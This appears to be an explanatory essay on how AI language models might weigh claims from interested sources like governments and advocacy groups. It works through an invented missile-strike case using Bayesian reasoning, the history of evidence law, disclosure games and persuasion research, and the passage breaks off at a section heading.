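# How AI systems should weigh governments and advocates as interested sources

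## What is an interested source, and why is it a problem for AI systems?

An interested source is a person or organisation that gains or loses depending on whether others believe what it says. Its stake may be money, legal liability, territory, reputation, donations or the success of a cause. Examples include a defendant who denies a theft, a ministry that counts the victims of an enemy's attack, and a campaign group that documents abuses by a government it opposes. An interested source may still be right, but its stake gives other people a reason to ask whether it would have said the same thing if the facts had been different.

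Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions about disputes of this kind for a great many people. A model asked who shelled a hospital, or how many people died in a famine, must choose which sources to rely on and how to word its reply, and often every informed source has a stake in the answer.

David Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748) lists the circumstances that make people doubt testimony: the witnesses contradict each other, they are few or of doubtful character, they hesitate or insist too strongly, or they "have an interest in what they affirm". Hume wanted the listener to weigh interest together with the other circumstances against experience. He also saw that the interest need not be selfish. A believer may know a story to be false and still repeat it with the best intentions, "for the sake of promoting so holy a cause".

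English law took a harder line until 1843, barring witnesses who had a direct interest in the outcome of a case, whatever they knew. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, Lord Denman asked the House of Lords to abolish the rule in March 1842. The Lord Chancellor pointed out that a direct interest of one shilling disqualified a witness, while a son who expected to inherit an estate worth £20,000 or £30,000 a year could testify in his father's lawsuit, because the law did not count an expectation as an interest. Lord Campbell observed that the courts had to guard against bias, and that they asked about interest only to judge that bias. Hansard also records that in the Commons the next year, the Solicitor-General complained that the rule shut out interested witnesses in the very cases where courts most wanted to hear them.

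The *Evidence Act, 1843* let these witnesses speak. Its preamble says that the people who decide a case should have full information and "exercise their Judgment on the Credit of the Witnesses". The Act stated explicitly that certain defendants' interest did not bar their testimony and affected only how far to believe them. Campbell had still wanted to exclude the parties to a lawsuit because, in his experience, people who swore for themselves "too often forgot what was right and wrong". The *Evidence Act 1851* admitted the parties too, with exceptions. In less than a decade, the law went from excluding interested sources to hearing them and weighing what they said.

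### An invented example: the market strike

Model designers face the same choice, and the Solicitor-General's complaint applies with more force, as an invented case shows. A missile hits a market in a border town in State B. State A, across the border, denies firing it. State B's health ministry says that 43 people died. A human rights non-governmental organisation (NGO) working in the region blames State A. No court has ruled. A user asks a model who fired the missile and how many people it killed.

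If there was a launch, State A's government knows more about it than anyone else. It knows what orders were given, where its batteries were and how many missiles are left. It also has the most to lose, because an admission could lead to sanctions, compensation claims or the prosecution of its officers. Even its knowledge has gaps, since the minister who issues the denial is probably repeating reports from commanders, who have their own interests to protect.

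The health ministry is the best-placed source on the death toll because hospitals and morgues send it names, ages and causes of death, but those records don't show which army fired. A high toll can bring State B sympathy, aid and weapons. However, its government has reasons to keep quiet about part of what happened if soldiers were sheltering among the stalls or if the missile was a stray from its own air defences.

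The NGO is an advocate, a group that works for a cause. Its staff may have interviewed survivors, photographed fragments and compared satellite images from before and after the strike. They probably haven't seen the launch site or any military records, so their case against State A is an inference from wreckage and testimony. The group stands to gain attention, donations and progress for its cause. It also risks its reputation for accuracy, which it will need the next time it accuses someone.

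Courts and international bodies usually arrive later and have less first-hand knowledge. A judge depends on evidence from parties and witnesses, although many courts can compel testimony and test it. A United Nations mission may have monitors in the town, or it may still be waiting for visas. Neither is entirely disinterested, though people tend to treat both that way because they neither carried out the attack nor suffered from it. A court cares about its own jurisdiction and standing, and an international body needs money and access from the states it reports on. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting sources, describes trust in institutions as generally good, but its ethics statement adds that interest groups can lobby and capture institutions, and that individuals on the margins can be more credible than the institutional view. Such individuals might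 include a stallholder who saw which direction the missile came from.

So nearly everyone who was close to the strike has a stake in it, and people without much of a stake almost all learned about it from someone who has one. A model that discarded interested sources would have almost no information left.

### Three meanings of "authoritative"

The common advice to follow the authoritative source in such disputes is less helpful than it seems, because "authoritative" can mean that a source is likely to be right, that it has the legal power to decide, or that the record in question originates with it.

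The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes theoretical authorities, whose judgment is a reason to believe something, from practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. A doctor making a diagnosis is a theoretical authority, and a legislature setting a speed limit is a practical one. Most theorists hold that drivers have a reason to obey the limit simply because a legitimate body issued it in the right form, whatever the limit is. Similarly, if the president of State A orders the army to cease fire, the order binds the army because the president gave it. But if the president says that the army never fired, holding the office does not make the claim true. The office gives the president good access to the facts, but the statement is only as reliable as the president's knowledge and candour.

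Record-keepers use the word in yet another sense. NIST's *Authoritative Source*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency about checking people's identities, defines such a source as one with access to accurate information from an issuing source, or with verified copies of it. NIST's *Issuing Source* defines an issuing source as the authority responsible for generating the data or documents. The agency notes that a policy decision often determines which sources count as authoritative. State B's health ministry is authoritative in this sense about its own casualty list, and anyone who wants to know what the list says should get it from the ministry, but the list may still be wrong. The Society of American Archivists' *authenticity*, a dictionary entry, makes the same point about records in general, that a document can be genuine and free from tampering while its content is unreliable.

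People most easily confuse these meanings when the source is a government. State A's government is the authority on what its criminal code says, because the state issued the text and its courts have the power to interpret it. But the government is only a well-informed party on whether its soldiers fired, and it has a great deal to lose.

Courts abroad may not treat a government's reading of its own law as final. In *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical*, American buyers of vitamin C accused Chinese exporters of fixing prices. The exporters replied that Chinese law had required it, and China's government supported them in a statement. The trial judge disagreed with that reading of Chinese law and, after a jury found against the exporters, awarded the buyers $147 million. An appeals court threw out the award because it considered itself "bound to defer" to the Chinese statement,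 as Jessica Gresko reported in *Supreme Court addresses question of foreign law in US courts*. Other American courts had been more willing to depart from a government's reading, for instance when it contradicted the government's earlier statements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Who Interprets Foreign Law in U.S. Federal Courts?*

The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the sceptics in June 2018. It held that a court owes a foreign government's submission "respectful consideration" but need not treat it as conclusive (quoted in Eichensehr, 2019, *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*). *Respectful consideration but not deference required on foreign law questions* (2018) lists factors for judges to weigh, including the statement's clarity, support, context and purpose, and the transparency of the foreign legal system. Judges have particular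 reason for care when the government has contradicted itself or offered its reading during the lawsuit. Several of these factors concern whether the government has a stake in the answer, and the Court wanted judges to consider them even when a government describes its own law, the subject on which its word ought to be strongest.

### Facts, legal categories and values

People arguing about the market strike may be disagreeing about facts, law or values. Whether State A fired the missile and how many people died are disputes over facts. Launch records, fragments and morgue registers bear on the answers, even if nobody ever sees them. Whether the strike was a war crime is a dispute over legal characterisation, which means applying a legal category to a set of facts. The answer depends on how the law defines the crime and on facts such as what the commander was aiming at and knew about the people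 in the market. Whether State B should negotiate, forgive or retaliate is a dispute over values. Facts matter to it, but two people could agree on all of them and still disagree about what to do.

A source's stake matters differently for facts, definitions and values. A source may misreport facts that only it can see, so outsiders must decide how far to trust it. A government's lawyers may describe the strike accurately but argue for a definition of a war crime that suits their client. Outsiders can read the treaty and test that argument without trusting the lawyers. The idea of an interested source hardly applies to values. State B's demand for justice is a position, so a model can report it as State B's without asking how State B knows it.

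The hard cases are claims that mix fact with legal judgment. "State A killed 43 civilians" gives a count, names a culprit and puts the dead in a legal category, because the law of war defines who is a civilian. A stallholder who belongs to a militia might or might not count as one. In the example, the count comes from the ministry, the NGO identifies the culprit, and no court has ruled on the status of the dead. "Massacre", "terrorist" and "occupied" also read like descriptions but include a judgment. Sources that agree on what happened can still dispute such a word, and sources that use the same word can disagree on what happened. A model has to separate the claims in a sentence before it can decide how much to trust a source on each.

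### How a model meets its sources

Much of what a model can say comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The collection includes ministry statements, NGO reports, court judgments, newspapers and public arguments about all of them. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model but does not store each document with a record of its source. A model may therefore repeat a claim that appeared on a thousand pages without any record that all of them copied one press release. Models also learn habits of trust from this text. *Whose Facts Win?* argues that training data reflect human preferences about credibility and that models implicitly learn them. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text encode expectations about how credible particular news outlets are.

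Pretraining also stops at some date. If the missile hit the market last week, the model depends on retrieval, in which software searches for documents, usually on the web, and gives their text to the model to use in its reply. The sources are now named, but which ones turn up depends on who has published, what the search engine ranks highly and which pages the software can open. In the first hours after the strike, the search could easily return State A's denial, State B's toll and a dozen news stories that repeat one or the other.

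The company that builds a model shapes how it handles interested sources, through further training and written instructions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out the behaviour it intends in a public document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that instructions may come from OpenAI, from developers who build products on the model or from users, and that each has an "authority level" that determines which prevails in a conflict. This authority is a power to direct the model and has no bearing on who is right about a missile. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, and OpenAI promises never to use its own system-level instructions to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. These rules don't settle what an objective answer looks like when every informed party has a stake. OpenAI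 has a stake too. One of the three goals in the Spec's preamble is to "Maintain OpenAI's license to operate", although OpenAI says that the preamble is there to help resolve ambiguities and is not a direct instruction to the model.

Newspaper readers meet interested sources every day, and a reader who trusts the wrong one about the market strike makes one mistake, which the next reader may not share. A popular model gives much the same answer to everyone who asks, so its mistakes do not cancel out. In November 2026 OpenAI's head of consumer products put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, 200 million more than two months before, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). (OpenAI is, of course, an interested source on the size of its own audience.)

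The model is also further from the evidence than the people whose work it draws on. A reporter can telephone the hospital, turn the fragment over or ask the ministry how it counts. A model answering a question about the strike usually has only text about these things, and often text about other text. It must judge a claim by how it reads, which can mislead it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found that models that could spot an impossible statistic on its own still gave it much of the weight of a valid one when combining four sources. The model also rarely has full information about the user's situation or what the user will do with the answer, as OpenAI concedes, so a student and an aid official deciding where to send ambulances may get the same paragraph.

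A model can also mislead users by dropping attribution, the words that say who made a claim. A newspaper usually names the ministry that gave a death toll. A model that has read the same story may write "the strike killed 43 people" as flatly as it would state the boiling point of water, and the user then has no sign that the figure came from a source with a stake in it. Attributing every claim can mislead users too. Suppose that radar tracks, fragments and intercepted orders all pointed to State A. A model that still wrote "the NGO blames State A, which denies responsibility" would make the denial seem more credible than the evidence allows, and a user who had asked who fired the missile would learn only what the NGO and State A say.

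## How much should a stake change the weight of a claim?

State A would probably deny hitting the market whether or not it fired the missile, so its denial should hardly change anyone's mind about who did, while an admission should change minds a great deal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large the difference is.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.50 corresponds to odds of 1, and a probability of 0.80 to odds of 4. When a source makes a statement, the listener revises the odds like this:

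*odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would make the same statement if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 leaves the listener's opinion unchanged. The source's stake affects this ratio only by changing what the source is likely to say.

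Suppose a listener starts out thinking State A is as likely as not to be responsible for a strike, so the odds are 1. Suppose also that State A must either admit or deny the strike, and would deny it with probability 0.9 if responsible and 0.998 if not. The likelihood ratio of a denial is 0.9 divided by 0.998, or about 0.90, so a denial lowers the odds to about 0.90 and the probability that State A is responsible from 0.50 to about 0.47. The corresponding probabilities of an admission are 0.1 and 0.002, so its likelihood ratio is 50, and an admission raises the probability from 0.50 to about 0.98.

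The listener could have predicted the denial with 95% confidence before State A said anything, so hearing it adds almost no information, whether or not it is true. Even an innocent State A therefore gains almost nothing from a truthful denial. A government can make its denials more informative only by being less predictable. If State A had a record of admitting half the strikes it carried out, its denial would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.5 and would lower the probability to 0.33.

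The same calculation works for the NGO that blames State A. An NGO that accuses readily would blame State A with probability 0.95 if State A were responsible and 0.40 if it were not. For an NGO that accuses only on strong evidence, those probabilities would be 0.80 and 0.05. The table starts from even odds each time and treats each statement separately.

| Statement | Probability if State A is responsible | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of responsibility afterwards |
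|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A denies the strike | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| State A admits the strike | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 | 0.98 |
| An NGO that accuses readily blames State A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.70 |
| An NGO that accuses only on strong evidence blames State A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.94 |

The two NGOs could have the same cause, donors and dislike of State A. Their accusations differ in weight because the cautious group rarely accuses an innocent state. To judge how much weight a source's claim deserves, the listener therefore needs to know both that the source has a stake and how it behaves when the facts go against it.

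Silence can also be informative. If the NGO that accuses readily investigates the strike and blames nobody, the probability that State A was responsible drops from 0.50 to about 0.08. The cautious group's silence lowers it only to 0.17, because that group often stays silent when it cannot prove its case.

All these results depend on guesses. A listener who started at 0.10 instead of 0.50 would reach only 0.21 after the ready accusation and 0.64 after the cautious one. The result for an admission is especially sensitive to the guess about how likely an innocent state is to confess. If that probability were 0.02 instead of 0.002, the likelihood ratio would fall from 50 to 5 and the result from 0.98 to 0.83. Nobody can measure such a probability precisely for a real government, although the government's past record gives some idea of it.

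### When nobody can check the claim

A death toll, unlike a claim about who fired a missile, can be wrong by a little or a lot. Subtracting the usual exaggeration from an exaggerated toll tends to fail, for reasons economists have studied. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who must act on what the sender says. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies. A later corrigendum (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was correct.

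The model assumes that sending a message does not itself reduce the sender's payoff and that the receiver cannot check the message. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) builds on the model and describes a standard version in which the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and both sides have quadratic preferences. The receiver's loss is the square of the distance between the receiver's action and the truth. The sender's loss is the square of the distance between that action and a point slightly above the truth. The gap between the truth and that point is the sender's bias, *b*.

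Suppose the market strike could have killed anywhere from 0 to 100 people, and an aid agency wants to send help in proportion to the true number. State B's health ministry wants help for ten more deaths than there were, so *b* is 0.1. If the agency believed every figure, the ministry would add ten. If the agency learned to subtract ten, the ministry would have a reason to add twenty, so the agency can't rely on any exact figure the ministry gives.

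A vague report can. Suppose that the ministry says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at some point *x* on the scale from 0 to 1. On hearing "low", the agency does best to plan for the middle of the lower range, *x*/2. On hearing "high", it plans for the middle of the upper range, (1 + *x*)/2. For the ministry to use the words honestly, it must have no preference between them when the toll is exactly at the line. The plan it would like, *x* + *b*, must then be halfway between the agency's two plans:

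*x* + *b* = (1 + 2*x*)/4, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the line falls at 0.3, or 30 deaths. The agency plans for 15 deaths when it hears "low" and for 65 when it hears "high". A ministry that knows of 29 deaths wants the agency to plan for 39. That is slightly closer to 15 than to 65, so the ministry truthfully says "low".

A smaller bias allows more detail. At 0.05, the ministry can use three ranges, with lines at about 13 and 47 deaths. The ranges get wider towards the top, so a high report is vaguer than a low one. As the bias grows, the single line moves down until, at a bias of 1/4, it reaches zero and the lower range disappears. At that bias or above, the ministry's reports are uninformative, and the agency should plan for 50 deaths whatever the ministry says. In Bayes' rule, every message then has a likelihood ratio of 1.

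*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* describes experiments testing the theory. Senders did transmit less information as their preferences moved away from the receivers', but their messages were consistently more informative than the theory predicts. Government spokespeople may not be as forthcoming, since the laboratory subjects had no superiors, war or career to consider.

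Governments and NGOs can also publish evidence that outsiders can verify, which the basic model rules out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts that model with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a source can withhold information but cannot lie. State A might hold radar logs that could clear it. If it publishes them and outsiders can authenticate them, its stake matters much less. If it refuses, outsiders have some reason to suspect that the logs would not clear it, though it may only want to hide how good its radar is.

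Reputation can also keep a source honest. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Olszewski in which the receiver thinks the sender may be someone who always tells the truth, and a strategic sender wants to be seen that way. If the sender wants this strongly enough, the only equilibrium is to reveal everything. An NGO that depends on being believed next year faces some of this pressure. Blume and colleagues also describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the receiver does not know how biased the sender is. An unbiased sender can then convey the exact truth when it is low but not when it is high. If State B's ministry might be exaggerating, outsiders have more reason to believe it when it reports six deaths than when it reports sixty.

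### How people discount interested sources

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far listeners ought to discount a source. Psychologists have tested what they do in practice.

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students booklets of four short articles on current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. The researchers wrote an article on each side of every question and credited the same text to different sources. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% had rated trustworthy in a survey five days earlier. Others read that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, which 1% trusted.

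Across the four topics, opinion moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases when students generally trusted the source, and in 6.6% when they did not. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of the quiz questions correctly, so they took in the articles attributed to distrusted sources such as *Pravda* but were less willing to accept their conclusions.

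After four weeks, the difference in opinion had disappeared because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by about 11 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by about 7. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students still remembered some of the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source, so their reason for rejecting it had faded. A model that reports a ministry's death toll without attribution immediately puts its user in a similar position, with a figure but no source to judge it by.

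The main analysis covered only 61 students, and the sources differed in more than their stakes. Oppenheimer had far more expertise in atomic engineering than a newspaper. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to sources' general credibility, but not how much of that response is due to their stakes.

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) came closer to separating the reasons for distrust. Wood (1978) describes the design in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a town in the American West whose main company was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech that favoured strict environmental measures. Some participants learned that the candidate had previously worked with environmental interests, and others learned of ties to industry. The audience for the speech was either company workers or a group of environmentalists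 and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

The candidate's past could suggest a knowledge bias, which is a distorted view of the issue, and the audience could suggest a reporting bias, which is an unwillingness to say what one really thinks. Participants who heard the environmentalist candidate take the expected side judged the candidate sincere but were less persuaded, because they thought the candidate saw the facts in a slanted way. When the speech suited its audience, participants judged the candidate insincere and were also less persuaded. In both cases, candidates were more persuasive when they went against the expected position.

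For the market strike, the two biases call for different checks. An NGO that has interviewed only refugees on State B's side of the border may report every word faithfully and still have a biased sample, so the check is to ask whom it failed to reach. If State B's ministry has a complete casualty list but publishes only the names of civilians, the remedy is to get the rest of the list.

Other experiments found that people give extra credit to a source that argues against its own interest. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had a criminal argue for stronger law enforcement, and he was very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being human chapter 8 persuasion*. Wood groups this study with others in which speakers who took unexpected positions generally seemed more honest, sincere, expert and impartial, and changed more minds. The effect did not always appear. In an experiment by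 Koeske and Crano, a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as one the audience had no expectations about.

These experiments measured persuasion, so they cannot show whether the listeners discounted by the right amount. There is some evidence that people reason in roughly the right way. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how well models guard against attempts to influence them, cites research finding that people consider scientific research less credible when they learn it was privately funded. According to recent work by Oktar and colleagues, a Bayesian model in which the listener reasons about an adviser's mind best explains how people make such judgments. But the review also cites work by Fang and colleagues, who found that listeners do not guard against speakers who anticipate this reasoning and exploit it. For example, a speaker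 who knows that audiences reward apparent candour can fake it.

### When a statement against interest deserves extra weight

A statement against interest harms the source that makes it, as State A's admission does. International courts give special weight to a government's admissions. Such statements can be strong evidence, as the likelihood ratio of 50 shows, but that ratio depends entirely on innocent states almost never confessing. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), a philosophical proposal for norms governing how AI systems form beliefs, sets conditions for giving these statements extra credit. The source must really have made the statement, the harm to the source must be real and relevant to its reliability, and the listener must know enough of the context to judge that harm.

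Suppose State B's intelligence service publishes a recording in which an officer of State A says "we hit the market". If the officer said it, the statement is against State A's interest. But outsiders have only State B's recording, and State B would benefit greatly if people believed it. Until someone authenticates the recording, it should carry the same weight as a claim by State B.

A claim that seems to hurt the speaker may also help it. A militia allied with State A might claim responsibility for the strike to look powerful to recruits, even if it fired nothing. The claim looks like an admission because it exposes the militia to retaliation, but it is meant as a boast to recruits. The probability of a false claim is then much higher than 0.002, so the likelihood ratio is smaller.

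A statement that ruins the person who makes it can still be false if the circumstances explain why they would make it. Peter Reilly signed a confession to murder little more than 24 hours after the killing. According to an account published by Pearson, the confession closely followed the explanation his interrogators had proposed. Reilly believed none of it when the questioning began but had come to accept it by the time he signed. Later events showed that it was untrue, but when Reilly tried to retract it, almost every official in the criminal justice system still found it convincing. The interrogation should have worried them, because a confession is far more likely to be false when it follows such questioning than when someone volunteers it. If an innocent person in that position would confess with probability 0.05, and a guilty one with probability 0.1, the confession would raise the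 probability of guilt only from 0.50 to 0.67.

Reilly's case also shows that arguing against one's interest removes only one reason for doubt. It suggests that the source isn't lying to help itself, but it may still be mistaken. For example, a minister of State A might sincerely but wrongly admit the strike after reading a confused report from the front.

Staged concessions are harder to judge, because the source says something damaging in order to gain from it. In one version, which trial lawyers call "stealing thunder", the defence reveals the worst evidence against its own client before the prosecution can, as the psychologist Kipling Williams explains in Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005). Loi points to a book on persuasion by Robert Cialdini, which similarly recommends admitting a weakness before presenting the strengths of a case. The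 audience may take the concession as a sign of honesty and become more receptive to what follows.

Loi argues that a persuasive purpose does not by itself make a concession worthless, and the market strike supports this. Suppose that investigators are about to publish radar tracks and State A announces that one of its missiles hit the market by accident while aiming at a barracks. Outsiders would have learned most of what State A admitted within days. Its statement is still strong evidence that the missile was its own, because a state that had not fired would have no reason to say it had. The claim about the barracks is weaker evidence, because State A would probably say that it had aimed at a military target whether or not it had, and the claim could protect its officers from a charge of deliberately attacking civilians. The admission is also weak evidence of State A's general honesty, since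 it had almost no alternative.

A listener should therefore divide such a statement into parts and ask whether the source would have said each one anyway. Crediting the whole announcement because one part of it hurt State A would reward State A for the tactic that Cialdini recommends.

### Is this an ad hominem fallacy?

An old objection to weighing a claim by the speaker's stake is that a listener should look at the evidence and ignore the speaker. Logic textbooks warn against the ad hominem fallacy, which means rejecting an argument because of who makes it. A valid proof remains valid when a liar writes it down, and an NGO's dislike of State A does not change the angle of a crater.

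The objection is right about evidence that the listener can inspect. Loi distinguishes such evidence, which includes mathematical proofs and demonstrations with transparent methods, from testimony, which the listener cannot verify directly. If the NGO publishes its satellite images, the coordinates and its method for working out the missile's direction, a qualified reader can repeat the analysis, and the group's motives add nothing to what the reader can see. But if the NGO reports that eleven survivors, whom it cannot name, saw the missile come from the east, the reader has to rely on the NGO. Its motives are then relevant evidence, because they bear on whether it would have reported survivors who said the opposite.

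Most reports contain both argument and testimony. Loi recommends checking the reasoning without regard to its author and considering the source only for premises that rest on the source's word. The two are not always easy to separate. An interested source can publish twenty authentic photographs and withhold another. Readers can check each published photograph, but they still have to take the source's word that the set represents the scene.

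It is a fallacy to treat a stake as proof that a claim is false. State B's ministry may want sympathy, but that does not show that its toll of 43 is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, a strong incentive to make a claim usually moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, the value at which the claim should not change the listener's opinion. The ministry's report would be evidence against the toll only if the ministry were more likely to report 43 deaths when the figure was false than when it was true. In the earlier example, even State A's self-serving denial moved the probability slightly in State A's favour.

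Listeners may misjudge what a source wants. Prejudice about refugees, for example, may lead them to assume that a refugee group will exaggerate, and so to discount its honest reports. Loi responds that expectations about a source must rest on its documented commitments and track record. This does not remove the risk, since marginal groups often have no documented record, but it lets others challenge the reason for the discount.

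A model usually has only text to work from, so it must treat more of a report as testimony than a human investigator would. It can check whether an NGO's casualty figures add up and whether the conclusion follows from the stated measurements. But if it can't see the satellite images, the NGO's statement that they show a launch site is also testimony.

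## What can be learned from several interested sources that disagree?

State A, State B and the NGO want the public to believe different things about the market strike. Economists have studied when a listener can still learn the truth from such sources. Much depends on whether the listener can check what they publish.

### When a source can hide evidence but not fake it

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, tested the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties can withhold evidence but cannot lie. Milgrom and Roberts found that a listener may not need competition if the listener reasons strategically and knows enough about the subject and the parties' motives.

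Suppose State B's health ministry has a complete register of the dead that it cannot forge, and wants an aid agency to believe the toll is as high as possible. Every toll from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the agency took silence to mean an average toll of 50, a ministry with more than 50 names would publish its register. Only ministries with 50 names or fewer would then stay silent, so the agency should take silence to mean 25. But then a ministry with 26 names would publish too. The argument repeats until the agency takes silence to mean that nobody died, and a ministry with even one name does better by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. The same reasoning applies to partial disclosure. If the ministry releases 30 death certificates out of 43, a sceptical agency plans for 30, so the ministry does better by releasing all 43.

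For this to work, the agency must know that the ministry wants a high figure, because a ministry hiding soldiers' deaths might stay silent about a high toll. The agency must also know that the register exists, and publishing must involve no expense or difficulty for the ministry.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) follows earlier work by Dye in allowing that a source may have nothing to disclose and no way to prove this. If the agency thinks there is only a 0.5 chance that the ministry has a register, a ministry with a low toll can pass for one without records. The ministry then publishes only tolls above about 41, and an agency that hears nothing should plan for 41. If the chance of a register is 0.9, the cutoff drops to 24. Silence therefore counts more against a source when the listener is more confident that the source knows the answer.

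A source can also choose not to investigate something. Escudé (2023) analyses a source that investigates in secret and has only a limited ability to misreport its findings. In equilibrium, the listener is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the source discovered. But the listener doesn't learn what the source chose not to look for, such as the number of deaths when a ministry never ordered a count.

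### How opposed sources can correct each other

Competition can help a listener who is not this shrewd. Suppose an agency believes whatever the published evidence suggests. State B publishes photographs of fragments with State A's markings, and the agency concludes that State A fired. If that is wrong, and State A has radar logs showing that one of State B's own air-defence missiles fell on the market, State A gains by publishing them. If the agency is right, State A has no genuine evidence that would change its mind. Either way, the agency reaches the truth without thinking about anyone's motives.

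A listener can learn the truth from interested sources that disagree if, for every false conclusion the listener might reach, at least one source would prefer the listener to know the truth and can prove it. Milgrom and Roberts found that when the sources' interests are opposed enough, competition between them can reduce or even remove the listener's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill. In other settings, the listener needs both competition and scepticism.

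Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) argue in *Competition in Persuasion* that competition tends to help because a source can add to what the others reveal but cannot take any of it away. In their analysis, adding sources or making their interests more opposed never reduces the amount of information revealed. But competition may produce different information instead of more, which can leave the listener worse off. They also assume that every source can get any evidence it likes without spending money or effort.

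In practice, somebody has to pay for the search for evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) explains why two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator when rewards depend only on the final decision. Suppose an inquiry can blame State A, blame State B or remain undecided. A search for evidence against State A succeeds with probability 0.5, as does a separate search for evidence against State B. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the inquiry stays undecided.

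Suppose each search for evidence on one side of a question has a 0.5 chance of success. A neutral investigator who is promoted only for a definite verdict then has a 0.5 chance of promotion after searching on one side. Searching on both sides doesn't improve that chance, because the probability that exactly one search succeeds is also 0.5. An investigator who finds evidence on both sides even has a reason to hide the evidence for one of them. With two advocates, each wins if its own search succeeds and its opponent's fails, which has a probability of 0.25. An advocate that doesn't search can't win, so both search if the prize is large enough to justify the effort.

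The advantage depends on how the investigator is rewarded. An employer who can see how hard the investigator looked can pay for thoroughness directly, and some investigators care more about a reputation for thoroughness than about reaching a quick verdict.

### When competition fails

The two sides may want to hide the same fact. Perhaps officers in both armies take a cut from smugglers who sell fuel in the market, and most of the victims died when the fuel caught fire. The two governments could argue about the missile for years without either mentioning the fuel. A third source, such as a local reporter, helps only if they know about the fuel trade and don't profit from it.

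One side may also control the site, so that the side with a motive to reveal the truth lacks the evidence. If the missile was State B's own, State A would be eager to publish the serial number, but State B's police have the fragments.

Unequal resources also make silence hard to interpret. An association of stallholders can't buy satellite images or hire a missile expert, so it may leave a false claim unanswered. A listener who treats every silence as an admission will hold the stallholders' lack of money against them.

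An additional source can even be harmful when publishing evidence is costly. Kartik and colleagues show that each source then discloses less if there are others, including opponents. Each expects the others' evidence to move the listener, on average, towards what it privately believes, so it has less reason to pay to disclose its own. The listener gains the new source's evidence but loses some of everyone else's, and may end up worse informed. The effect reverses when concealing evidence is costly instead. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that the American road safety regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. If State A and State B faced penalties like that, adding a source would make them both more forthcoming.

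Sources with opposed interests are much less useful when nobody can check their claims. Vaccari (2023), in *Competition in costly talk*, studies two fully informed opponents who try to sway a listener's choice between two options. The listener learns nothing from them if they can lie without consequences, and everything if they can't lie at all. Vaccari focuses on the cases in between, where bigger lies have worse consequences for the liar. Each source then sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. When their advice conflicts, the listener knows at least one of them is misreporting and the truth is somewhere between the two reports, but often can't work out where.

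If the two sources are alike in every relevant way, Vaccari's listener does best to follow the one with the more extreme report. This rule would be dangerous in disputes between states, because some governments face much lighter consequences for lying than others. A government that controls its own press and courts can make extreme claims with little risk.

Competition may not protect naive listeners. In an experiment described in *Trust me* (2022), sellers with low-quality products lied more when they had a competitor, and buyers did not adjust their beliefs enough. Ispano and Schwardmann (2016) show theoretically, in *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers*, that neither competition nor the presence of shrewder customers necessarily protects naive ones. Sellers competing for a buyer probably resemble two NGOs appealing to the same donors more than two states accusing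 each other, so these results are weaker evidence about the market strike.

### Points that both sides concede

Suppose State A says that a strike killed at least 20 people, and State B says it killed 43. Both accept that at least 20 died, although State A would prefer a lower number. State A's concession is valuable because it had a reason to dispute a false figure and a public opportunity to do so. A user who knows nothing else about the strike can rely on "at least 20" more than on either government's full account.

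Rival claims set limits on the truth only if the two sources are wrong in opposite directions. If State B left its dead soldiers off the list and State A doesn't know about them, the true toll could be 60 rather than somewhere between 20 and 43.

Claims that both sides accept can also be wrong. Both governments may have taken the time of the strike from the same mistaken news report. State A might notice the mistake but leave it uncorrected because correcting it would reveal how closely it was watching the town. The two governments' accounts of the fuel trade would match because both were lying about it.

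### How much a second source adds

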